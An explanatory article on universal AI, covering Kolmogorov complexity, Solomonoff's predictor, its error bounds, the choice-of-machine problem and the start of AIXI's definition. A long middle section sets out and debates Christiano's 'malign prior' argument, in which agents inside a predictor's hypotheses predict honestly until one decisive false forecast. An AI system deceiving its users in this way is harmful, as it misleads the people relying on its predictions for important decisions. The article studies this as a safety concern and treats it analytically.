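# Universal AI: could an agent built on prediction solve almost any problem?

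## The question and the ideas it rests on

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is the mathematical study of agents that begin without knowledge of their task and learn it from experience. An agent here is any system that receives observations, takes actions and has a goal. The theory combines two older subjects. Algorithmic information theory measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Sequential decision theory works out the best actions when outcomes are uncertain and earlier choices affect later ones. The theory's best-known agent is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

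The field's central question is whether a single method, with no prior knowledge of the task, could predict and act well enough to solve almost any well-posed problem. A problem is well posed if there is a way to score attempts at solving it. For example, a proof checker can accept or reject a proof, and the rules of chess determine who won. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because defining those problems is itself a challenge.

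### Three separate claims

Discussions of universal AI often conflate three claims: that such a method exists as a mathematical object, that a computer could run it in reasonable time, and that engineers could build something like it. Some of these claims are much better established than others.

A theorem supports the existence of a universal agent. According to the theorem, as stated in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI collects the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI need not do best in any particular environment. For example, a program that can already play chess will beat it at chess for a while. The theorem covers the physical world only if a computer can in principle simulate every physical process, which most researchers accept but a few, such as Roger Penrose, dispute.

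AIXI, the ideal method, is incomputable, meaning that no program outputs its actions exactly, however long it runs. Algorithms that approximate it improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues add that the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for each steady gain, because there are so many programs to try. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, programs of 100 bits, which is the length of about a dozen typed characters. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg answered "Not quite" when he asked whether defining such agents had solved artificial intelligence.

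Whether anyone can build something like it is an open empirical question. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern combustion engine. They also think that training a very large model to predict text may count as a resource-bounded approximation of the ideal, though they call the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive. The founders of AIXI Labs, a safety research group founded in 2026, make a stronger claim. They believe that agents which learn continually over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they concede that the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on their announcement replied that one can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI on paper, but that this is no reason to expect the systems companies actually train to do the same. That seems right,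 because what those systems become depends on how people train them and what they reward, which no theorem about the limit can settle.

### What "no knowledge" can mean

A method that starts with no assumptions at all cannot learn anything. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show this with a small example. An unknown function assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range, and we observe that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible values for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, but a learner that treats all of these functions as equally likely has learned nothing from the data about where 0 goes, and its guess is no better than chance.

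This is a "No Free Lunch" theorem. Experience with other tasks doesn't help, because guessing the next task from earlier ones is another prediction problem, and the same counting argument applies. Evolution doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures born with random functions. Each day, selection kills every creature whose function gives the wrong answer. After three days, all the survivors have the three tested answers right, but on the fourth day, with a new input, they survive no more often than chance.

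So a universal method can do without knowledge of the task, but it needs some initial preference among explanations. Universal AI gives more weight to those that a short program can express. This preference needs a defence, and calling it "simplicity" does not provide one, because Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of starting probabilities amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. The choice of language therefore matters, and in universal AI, choosing a machine fixes the language.

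### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads a symbol from the tape, and the rules determine what it writes and how it moves along the tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine using one fixed table of rules. Its input starts with a description of the machine to imitate, and the rest is the program for that machine. The description works like an interpreter, the software that lets a laptop run Python.

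The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal machine. A program can print a 64-bit string of alternating 0s and 1s by repeating "01" 32 times. A string produced by 64 coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Most strings are like the coin-flip string. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits and fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> programs shorter than n bits, so some strings have no shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

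Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant. Suppose a string x has a 400-bit program in Python, and a Python interpreter takes 100,000 bits in the language of the reference machine. Then K(x) on the reference machine is at most 100,400. The extra 100,000 bits are negligible for a string of a billion bits but far exceed the length of a hundred-bit string, and a contrived choice of machine can make any particular short string look simple. In prediction, the harm from a bad choice of machine is also bounded by a constant. For agents that act, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that no such guarantee is known and describes choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically.

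### Uncomputable, but approachable

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could, and it were 10,000 bits long. Then a slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. But no program under a million bits can print that string, so this is a contradiction.

We can still approximate K(x) from above. We run all programs side by side, giving each a few steps at a time and gradually starting new ones. Whenever a program prints exactly x and stops, we record its length if it is the shortest so far. For the string of repeated "01"s, the first success might be a program that contains all 64 bits, followed later by a shorter one that uses a loop. The recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when it has. A shorter program may still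 be running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether a running program will ever stop (the halting problem).

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity of this kind "limit computable". A program for it is an anytime algorithm, meaning one can interrupt it at any moment and read off a provisional answer. That answer will be close to the correct one once the program has run long enough, but how long that takes is unknown. They argue that an ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical work. AIXI as Hutter defined it is not limit computable, although a version whose expected reward may fall slightly short of the best possible is.

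### Updating over a list of hypotheses

The rule for learning is Bayes' rule. It takes a list of hypotheses with starting probabilities, called the prior, and revises them in the light of data:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and P(D | h) is the probability of the data D under h. Dividing by the sum over the whole list of hypotheses makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

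Legg gives the example of a coin that has two heads, two tails, or one of each, with each possibility starting at probability 1/3. The coin lands heads four times in a row. This has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed, 1/16 if it is fair, and 0 if it is two-tailed. After the update, the coin is two-headed with probability 16/17 and fair with probability 1/17. To predict the fifth flip, a Bayesian averages the predictions from all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, so the probability of heads is 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2, or 33/34.

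The two-tailed coin is now permanently ruled out, because no later data can raise a probability of zero. A hypothesis that was never on the list also has probability zero, so if the real coin lands heads nine times in ten, this learner will never find that out. Theorems about Bayesian agents therefore usually require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true process has some positive weight from the start. Universal AI is meant to meet that condition by listing every computable process.

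The hypotheses on an infinite list cannot all have equal weight, because any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity, so some have to start out less likely than others. Legg gives the example of the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. The odd numbers fit it, and so does the formula 2n − 1 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), but the next term is 9 for the odd numbers and 33 for the formula. Applying Bayes' rule to the four terms eliminates neither hypothesis and leaves their relative weights unchanged. The prior favours 9 if it gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer programs to state.

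### The loop of action, observation and reward

In sequence prediction the learner only observes, but in Hutter's more general setting it also acts. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment, meaning whatever the agent interacts with, returns an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines that share two tapes, with each machine reading what the other writes. Each machine also has a private working tape that the other cannot access. The private tapes are an idealisation, since a real agent runs on hardware that its environment can affect.

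A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The value of a policy is the total future reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less, which is called discounting. Leike and Hutter define it, at step t, as a weighted average:

$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k\, r_k\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$$

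The reward at step k is r<sub>k</sub>, its weight is γ<sub>k</sub>, and 𝔼 is the expected value. The weights must have a finite sum, or an agent that runs forever could not compare two policies that both keep earning reward forever. The horizon is how far ahead the agent effectively looks. A hard horizon of m steps gives weight 1 to rewards up to step m and 0 to all later rewards.

The right action can depend on the weights. Suppose an agent can choose between 1 point now and 3 points ten steps later. If each step of delay takes off a tenth of the remaining weight, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.05, so the agent should wait. If each step takes off a fifth, the later reward is worth about 0.32, so the agent should take the point now. Genewein and colleagues stress that no choice of weights is uniquely correct for tasks without a fixed end. Someone therefore has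 to choose the weights, even for a universal agent.

### Three unlike tasks in the same loop

When the task is to continue a sequence, the agent's action is a guess at the next term, its observation is the term that appears, and its reward is 1 for a correct guess. The guess doesn't affect the sequence, so an agent that tries to get each guess right also does best in the long run. Besides the predicted probabilities, it needs only a rule for choosing a guess from them, such as picking the most likely term. Hutter shows that his framework reduces exactly to ordinary Bayesian prediction if the agent already knows the true probabilities. But if it has to learn them, the two are no longer exactly equivalent even for this task, and he could prove only a weak bound on the agent's errors in a very limited setting.

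In chess, maximising the next reward does not maximise the total. The agent's actions are its moves, its observations are the opponent's replies, and it receives a reward of 1 only at the end of a game it has won. Hutter notes that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, even if it also received smaller rewards for capturing pieces. The agent has to plan many steps ahead, alternating between its own possible moves and the likely replies. It also has to learn the rules by trying things, so what it learns depends on what it tries. The same is true of optimisation problems, where an agent looking for the lowest point of an unknown function learns the function's height only where it chooses to measure.

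A theorem prover faces almost no uncertainty of that sort. Its action is to submit a text, and its environment is a proof checker that returns 1 if the text is a valid proof of the given statement. An agent that knows the checker's rules has nothing left to learn about its environment, but it still has to find a proof. With unlimited time, it could list all texts in order of length and check each one. If the shortest proof has a thousand symbols from an alphabet of a hundred, that means checking up to about 10<sup>2000</sup> texts. If no proof exists, the search never ends. Prediction can help by suggesting which texts to try first, but most of the computation is still search. The loop doesn't count this computation, because it measures time in exchanges with the environment and lets an ideal agent compute for as long as it likes between two actions. Theorem proving is therefore easy for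 the ideal agent, although it is very hard for any program that runs on a real computer.

### From Solomonoff to the present

Ray Solomonoff presented the idea of weighting hypotheses by program length in 1960 and published it at length in 1964. Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed the complexity measure in 1965, and in 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that shares computing time among all candidate programs. Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory in 2000, and a small group of researchers continued the work for the next quarter of a century. Interest picked up in 2025. That July, Hutter (2025), in *AIT&ML Community Hub*, announced a website for researchers in the field and a symposium in London. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extended the theory to several agents learning about each other, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial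 Intelligence* (2025) extended AIXI to goals other than reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) followed in February. The third symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning, held at Oxford in July 2026, had a particular focus on AI safety. Hutter is research director of AIXI Labs, where he works with Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar on applying results about idealised agents to agents built on language models.

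## Solomonoff's universal predictor

Solomonoff's predictor takes a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. It applies Bayes' rule to every computable explanation of the sequence, giving shorter explanations higher prior probabilities. It has the strongest theorems of any construction in universal AI, and AIXI contains a version of it.

### The universal prior

Imagine a universal Turing machine whose program comes from coin flips. Someone tosses a fair coin again and again and writes the results on the input tape as 0s and 1s, and the machine runs whatever program they happen to spell. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so

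$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the asterisk stands for anything the machine U prints after x. The sum includes each program once, at the point where U has read just enough of the tape to print x. The predicted probability that 0 comes after x is M(x0)/M(x).

The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else. Mathematicians call a function with this shortfall a semimeasure. Rescaling the predictions makes them add up to 1.

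An equivalent definition starts from processes instead of programs. A process ν assigns a probability ν(x) to each string x, and the prior is a weighted average over all of them:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the process. The list contains every computable process, along with some semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that they agree up to a constant factor. For example, a fair coin is a process, and the matching program is "copy the rest of the input to the output", since the rest of the input consists of coin flips. If that instruction takes 3 bits, printing a given 8-symbol string takes those 3 bits and 8 particular flips, which have a chance of 2<sup>−11</sup>. Multiplying the coin's weight, 1/8, by the chance of the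 string, 1/256, gives the same result.

### Three explanations of 01010101

Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and there are only three hypotheses. "Alternate" prints 0 and 1 in turn forever and takes 5 bits to describe. "Fair coin" takes 3 bits. "Switch" prints eight alternating symbols, then only 1s, and takes 12 bits.

| Hypothesis | Length | Starting weight | Probability of the data | Weight × probability | Share after the data |
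|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 128/4096 | 97.7% |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/256 | 2/4096 | 1.5% |
| Switch | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 1/4096 | 0.8% |

"Fair coin" begins with four times the weight of "alternate", but this ratio halves with every symbol that "alternate" predicts correctly. After eight symbols, "alternate" has 64 times the weight of "fair coin". "Switch" also fits the data perfectly and has less weight than "alternate" only because it is longer. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1 under "alternate", 1/2 under "fair coin" and 0 under "switch". The weighted average is 129/131, or about 98.5%.

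If the next symbol is 1, "alternate" is ruled out. "Fair coin" and "switch" are then equally likely, so the probability of another 1 is 75%. Solomonoff's predictor does the same calculation with infinitely many hypotheses.

### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the process that really generates the sequence. A forecaster who knew μ would give the correct probability at every step. Solomonoff proved that his predictor's probabilities approach the correct ones, and that its total error along the way is finite. For sequences of 0s and 1s,

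$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

where x<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the sequence before step t. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 35, however long the sequence. A forecast that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.01 to that total, so the predictor can afford about 3,500 such forecasts in an infinite sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (Hutter, 1999) calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity.

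The proof starts from a property called dominance. The true process is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ, and no term is negative, so

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) therefore never exceeds 2<sup>K(μ)</sup>, and its natural logarithm never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each step. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The squared error at each step is at most half the relative entropy, so adding up the steps gives the bound.

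A simpler version of this argument covers sequences without randomness. Suppose the predictor always picks the symbol to which it gives the higher probability. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence falls by at least half. But dominance keeps that probability from falling below 2<sup>−K</sup>. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence with a complexity of 100 bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the sequence's complexity.

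Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers a forecaster who loses between 0 and 1 point at each step, depending on the guess and the outcome. For a 100-bit process, the square root of the universal predictor's expected total loss exceeds that of the fully informed forecaster by at most about 12. If the informed forecaster's expected loss is 10,000 points, the universal predictor's is at most about 12,500. If the informed forecaster's is a million, the universal predictor's is less than 3% higher.

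The theorem has two weaknesses. First, the bound scales with K(μ), which may be huge for processes of practical interest. If describing a process takes a billion bits, the bound is about 350 million, and since no single squared error can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first 350 million symbols. Second, the theorem limits the sum of the errors but not when they happen. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, the probability that the predictor gives to a wrong symbol at step t is at least roughly 2<sup>−K(t)</sup>, so predictions are occasionally poor at steps with a short description. This happens because hypotheses like "switch" have to include the time of the change. A change at step 1,000,000 takes fewer bits to describe than one at step 7,318,406, so the predictor gives it more weight.

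### What if nature is not computable?

The theorem assumes that some process on the list generated the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls this a real assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate. We can avoid it by comparing the predictor with its rivals instead of with the truth. Any forecasting method that people can carry out is presumably computable, even if nature is not.

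The comparison uses logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome given probability 1/2 and 3 bits for one given probability 1/8. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the guarantee from dominance in three lines. On any sequence, the universal predictor's total loss exceeds that of any rival machine by less than the length of a program for that rival. If a weather service's forecasting software takes up 10 million bits, the universal predictor will never fall more than 10 million bits behind it, even if no program could generate the weather. Rivals can still have lower loss on particular sequences. For example, a machine that always predicts 0 has no loss on a sequence of 0s, while the universal predictor has a small loss as it learns the pattern.

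Neither guarantee depends on giving short programs more weight. Sterkenburg proves both for a mixture with any positive weights, and the proofs use only the weight of the process or rival being considered. The 2<sup>−K</sup> weights make the constant small for simple processes but large for complex ones. This is useful if the world is simple, but it gives no reason to believe that the world is simple. Sterkenburg therefore criticizes the claim that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

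### Why no program can do it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor is universal, because each one fails on some computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can build such a sequence by running the predictor at each step and appending a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence and loses at least 1 bit at every step.

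The procedure that approximates K also works for M, except that it adds 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> to a running total whenever the output of a program of length ℓ begins with x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it. But a prediction is the ratio of M(x0) to M(x), and because both totals are still rising, the estimated ratio may go up or down at any time. Leonid Levin made this framework rigorous around 1970. Sterkenburg interprets it as an attempt to escape Putnam's argument by requiring less than full computability, and concludes that a generalised form of the argument defeats it.

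### How much depends on the machine

Program lengths depend on the universal machine, so each machine has its own universal prior. In the example above, suppose another machine swaps two of the lengths, so that "switch" takes 5 bits and "alternate" takes 12. After 01010101, the predictor now gives "switch" a 97.7% share and puts the probability that the next bit is 1 at 98.5%, which reverses its earlier forecast from the same data.

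If the sequence alternates, the ninth symbol is 0, which rules out "switch". "Alternate" and "fair coin" then have equal shares, and after ten more symbols "alternate" has 99.9%. The swap adds 7 bits of logarithmic loss in total, the difference between the two lengths, and about 6 of these bits come from the ninth symbol.

The usual defence of the theory generalises this. On any sequence, the extra loss from using one machine instead of another is at most about the length of an interpreter that runs the second machine's programs on the first, so enough data will outweigh it.

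However, the constant may exceed all the data one will ever have. If the interpreter is 100,000 bits long, the bound allows more than 16,000 mistakes as bad as the one on the ninth symbol. That hardly matters for a predictor that reads trillions of symbols of text, but for a doctor with the records of a few hundred patients, the choice of machine may always decide the forecast.

Philosophers know a version of this problem as the grue paradox. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* compares "all emeralds are green" with "all emeralds found until 2020 are green, and later ones are blue". Both fit the observations made before 2020. The first looks simpler, but the second is shorter in a language that has a basic word, "grue", for things that are green until 2020 and blue afterwards. A rule for choosing a "natural" machine would settle such cases. Hutter calls finding such a rule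 the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the possibility that complexity is subjective because the machine can be chosen freely.

Two further results weaken the defence. Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge, though no computable process is likely to produce them. The second result concerns two replies that defenders give to critics. They answer the worry about the choice of machine by pointing out that different universal priors converge as data come in, and the worry about uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies are in tension. Universal priors converge because they dominate each other, meaning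 that each gives some weight to the other's forecasts. Computable approximations need not do so. People who use different approximations, which are all that anyone can use, therefore lack the guarantee of convergence that made the choice of machine seem harmless.

### What prediction alone can solve

Many tasks can be treated as prediction tasks. Hutter points out that classification and regression are examples. The sequence consists of questions and their answers, such as images and labels, and the predictor fills in the next answer. The predictor can also handle decisions that do not affect what happens next. For example, taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so the decision depends only on the chance of rain and how bad it would be to get wet.

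The method also deals with a difficulty in ordinary statistics. Suppose we have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and started by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely. The standard calculation gives a 99.9% chance that the next raven is black, but only a 0.1% chance that the next million all are. The hypothesis that all ravens are black starts with probability zero and stays there, because 100% is a single point on a continuous scale. In the universal prior, "always black" is a short program with a positive weight, so its probability can rise towards 1 as we see more black ravens.

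Solomonoff's predictor does not choose actions that change its data, but an agent does. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not see what another would have done, and a bad choice can end the sequence of observations altogether. An agent therefore has to weigh what it might learn against what it might lose. Some choices of universal machine are also ruinous for an agent, however much data it receives.

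The theory also ignores computing time. M weights a program by its length, so a program that needs a trillion years to print its first symbol counts as much as an instant one of the same length. This is one reason people who want usable predictors turn to learned approximations such as neural networks. Ignoring computing time also gives weight to some very strange hypotheses.

### Christiano's argument that the prior is malign

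In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some of these hypotheses contain intelligent beings who would manipulate the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

A short program can simulate a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, yet it can produce very complicated patterns. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern capable of evolving intelligent life would take about 8 more bytes, and a rule for reading output from the grid about 2. The total is perhaps 16 bytes, though Xu gives a range from 10 to 1,000. Running time doesn't count against a program, so this one can simulate billions of years of evolution before it prints anything.

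The next premise is that some of the beings in such universes have goals and gain control over their surroundings. They discover that their own physics is simple, and infer that programs simulating their universe have substantial weight in the universal prior, so anyone elsewhere who relies on that prior is partly relying on them. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a motive to influence the predictions made there. They work out which places in their world a short program would be likely to read from, and write predictions of someone else's data there. These predictions are accurate until a false one would change an important decision, and then they write the false one.

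This matters only if the simulated beings compete with straightforward explanations of the data. Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type next. A straightforward program might simulate our universe from its beginning and then pick out the typing. The laws of physics may be short, but identifying one keyboard on one planet takes many bits. A shorter program might instead simulate another universe whose inhabitants have already located that person for their own reasons. Xu compares this to a programming trick. In an imaginary version of Python that requires every character of code to appear ten times in a row, the shortest way to write most programs is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that executes it.

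The inhabitants can also gain an advantage by choosing their targets. A civilisation can concentrate on imitating streams of data that feed important decisions, made by people whose universal machine gives the civilisation's own universe a short description, rather than spread its weight very thinly over every possible stream. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these guesses give the civilisation an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

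### Would the manipulation work?

LessWrong hosted much of the debate, and its index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject from June 2018 to April 2025. Some objections concern the mechanism. Beings inside a simulation cannot see the output tape, so they do not know which part of their world the program reads. The simplest places to read from may also be out of their reach. For example, a program might sample a cell of the Game of Life from the first moment, long before anyone evolved to control it. Xu reports Christiano's reply that honest hypotheses face the same difficulty, because reading a particular keyboard from a particular year is not a simple way to sample a universe either. The manipulators need only find a simpler channel than that, and they can write to many channels at once.

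Another objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then betrays its user should be longer than one that stays honest, just as the program "switch" is longer than "alternate". Xu answers that the betrayal follows from the plans of the beings, who arise from the simple laws of their universe, so nobody has to write the betrayal or its timing into the program.

Manipulation would also take a lot of computing power, because the beings must simulate other universes to find out who uses the prior and for what. They could use that power for things they value at home. If many civilisations push in different directions, their influence might cancel out. Xu responds that a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and that civilisations could take turns by each acting with a small probability. This is possible, but it adds assumptions about what unknown beings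 would want and how well they would coordinate.

In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist raised a sharper version of the problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The manipulators live in a computable universe, so they cannot compute the universal prior. For the argument to work, understanding the prior well enough to control it must take less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible in general but doesn't establish one here, where the manipulators would have to forecast the decisions of people with access to something the manipulators can only approximate.

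### Do the error bounds rule it out?

The convergence theorem seems to be a strong reply. If the true process is computable, the predictor's total error is finite, so false predictions must eventually stop having much weight. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this case in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He argued that with enough data, manipulators have no freedom left, because they lose their influence if they deviate from the best available forecast. He added that the guarantee fails when the world contains the predictor or depends on its outputs, because such a world is not computable. He therefore sees manipulation as a symptom of the theory's known trouble with predictors that are part of the world.

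Christiano answered that manipulators could behave perfectly except on important decisions where nobody finds out the right answer in time. The theorem allows this, because a bound of 35 on the total squared error still permits about 35 confident and completely wrong forecasts, and it doesn't limit the harm each one does. If one forecast decides whether to build an irreversible technology, a later correction doesn't help. Wentworth agreed that feedback was close to the central issue, though he saw it mainly as a question of whether one could assemble suitable training data beforehand.

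### Counting the bits

Cole Wyeth was at first sceptical of Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign. He thought that if the prior gives weight to the idea that we live in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, rather than see this as an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why he came to take the argument more seriously. Wyeth calls the universe that uses the prior Predictoria and the one that tries to influence it Adversaria.

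Wei Dai compared the two explanations that Predictoria's predictor must weigh. The true one consists of the laws of physics, Predictoria's starting conditions, and a pointer to where the data come from. The other consists of the laws of physics, Adversaria's starting conditions, and a pointer to a simulation of Predictoria. If both universes have the same laws, the two descriptions may be about equally long. Dai argued that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the real Predictoria, so together they would far outweigh it.

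Wyeth doubts that the number of copies helps so much. Singling out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, which lowers the weight of each copy by a factor of about a trillion, so all of them together weigh no more than a single copy that needs no such label. He does accept that Adversaria has an advantage in the pointer. Solomonoff's predictor does not assume that its data come from a computer or a robot rather than, say, the inside of a star, so the honest explanation needs bits to locate an intelligent observer. Adversaria is interested only in decision makers, so its simulations already include most of that information. Wyeth does not find it obvious whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits than the honest pointer.

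He also says the scenario requires Adversaria to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly, have a great deal of computing power, and care very much about universes it can never visit. It may have to coordinate with others like it. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria. Manipulation also becomes harder over time, because moments with short descriptions, when an intervention can be specified briefly, become rarer as a sequence grows. But this happens very slowly, so the threat could affect Predictoria's decisions for many years.

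### Is the fault in Solomonoff's prior?

If the problem arises because the prior ignores running time, penalising slow programs might solve it. The speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Xu suggests that simulated civilisations would then get less weight relative to faster programs. But the penalty is modest. A simulation of 10<sup>60</sup> steps adds about 200 bits, or 25 bytes, which is well within the uncertainty of Xu's other estimates. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program might run a search that finds a slower program with its own goals.

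A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a firmer limit, allowing only programs up to a fixed length and running time. This predictor is computable and keeps a version of the error bound relative to any efficient program. Another commenter objected that a program with goals could meet the same bound by predicting well almost always and carefully choosing its one false prediction. The objection seems right about the bound, but it doesn't show that such a program would be among the shortest.

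Xu also considers choosing the universal machine at random, for example by basing it on precise historical data. Manipulators who could not work out which machine we used could not target it. This defence depends on our history being difficult for them to simulate in such detail.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thinks the problem extends well beyond Solomonoff's prior. In her review of Xu's post, she attributes it to the combination of a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. Any such agent must explain why it sees the world from its particular position, and "someone is simulating me" can be a very simple explanation. In her view, changing how heavily the prior penalises computation does not solve this, and a robust defence needs hypotheses about the whole world instead of one observer's data.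 Christiano agreed that this would remove one of the manipulators' advantages but doubted that it would be enough.

Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, a situation people should avoid anyway. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The published estimates are too rough to settle the matter. Xu puts the size of a simulated universe at between 10 and 1,000 bytes, and a difference of 10 bytes changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2<sup>80</sup>, or about a trillion trillion.

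## AIXI: prediction joined to planning

Solomonoff's predictor forecasts a sequence that it cannot influence. AIXI uses a version of this predictor to forecast what would follow from each of its possible actions, then acts to collect the most reward. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) claimed that such an agent behaves optimally in any computable environment, and his examples included poker, auctions and driving a car. Later results, several co-authored by Hutter, showed that this claim was too strong. AIXI is optimal in one exact sense, but that sense depends on the prior, and a bad prior can keep the agent from ever learning what it needs to know.

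### The equation from the inside out

Suppose the agent will live for m steps and now has to choose its action at step k. Let a<sub>i</sub> be its action at step i, r<sub>i</sub> the reward, and e<sub>i</sub> the percept, which is the observation and the reward together. In the form that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives, apart from small changes of notation, AIXI's action is

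$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The condition under the last sum means that program q prints the percepts e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>m</sub> when it receives the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>. The program receives the actions one at a time and must print each percept before the next action arrives, so no environment can respond to an action the agent has not yet taken.

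The innermost sum weights programs by their length, as Solomonoff's predictor does, but here each program describes how an environment responds to actions. The sum covers only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, so AIXI learns only by eliminating the programs that each new percept contradicts.

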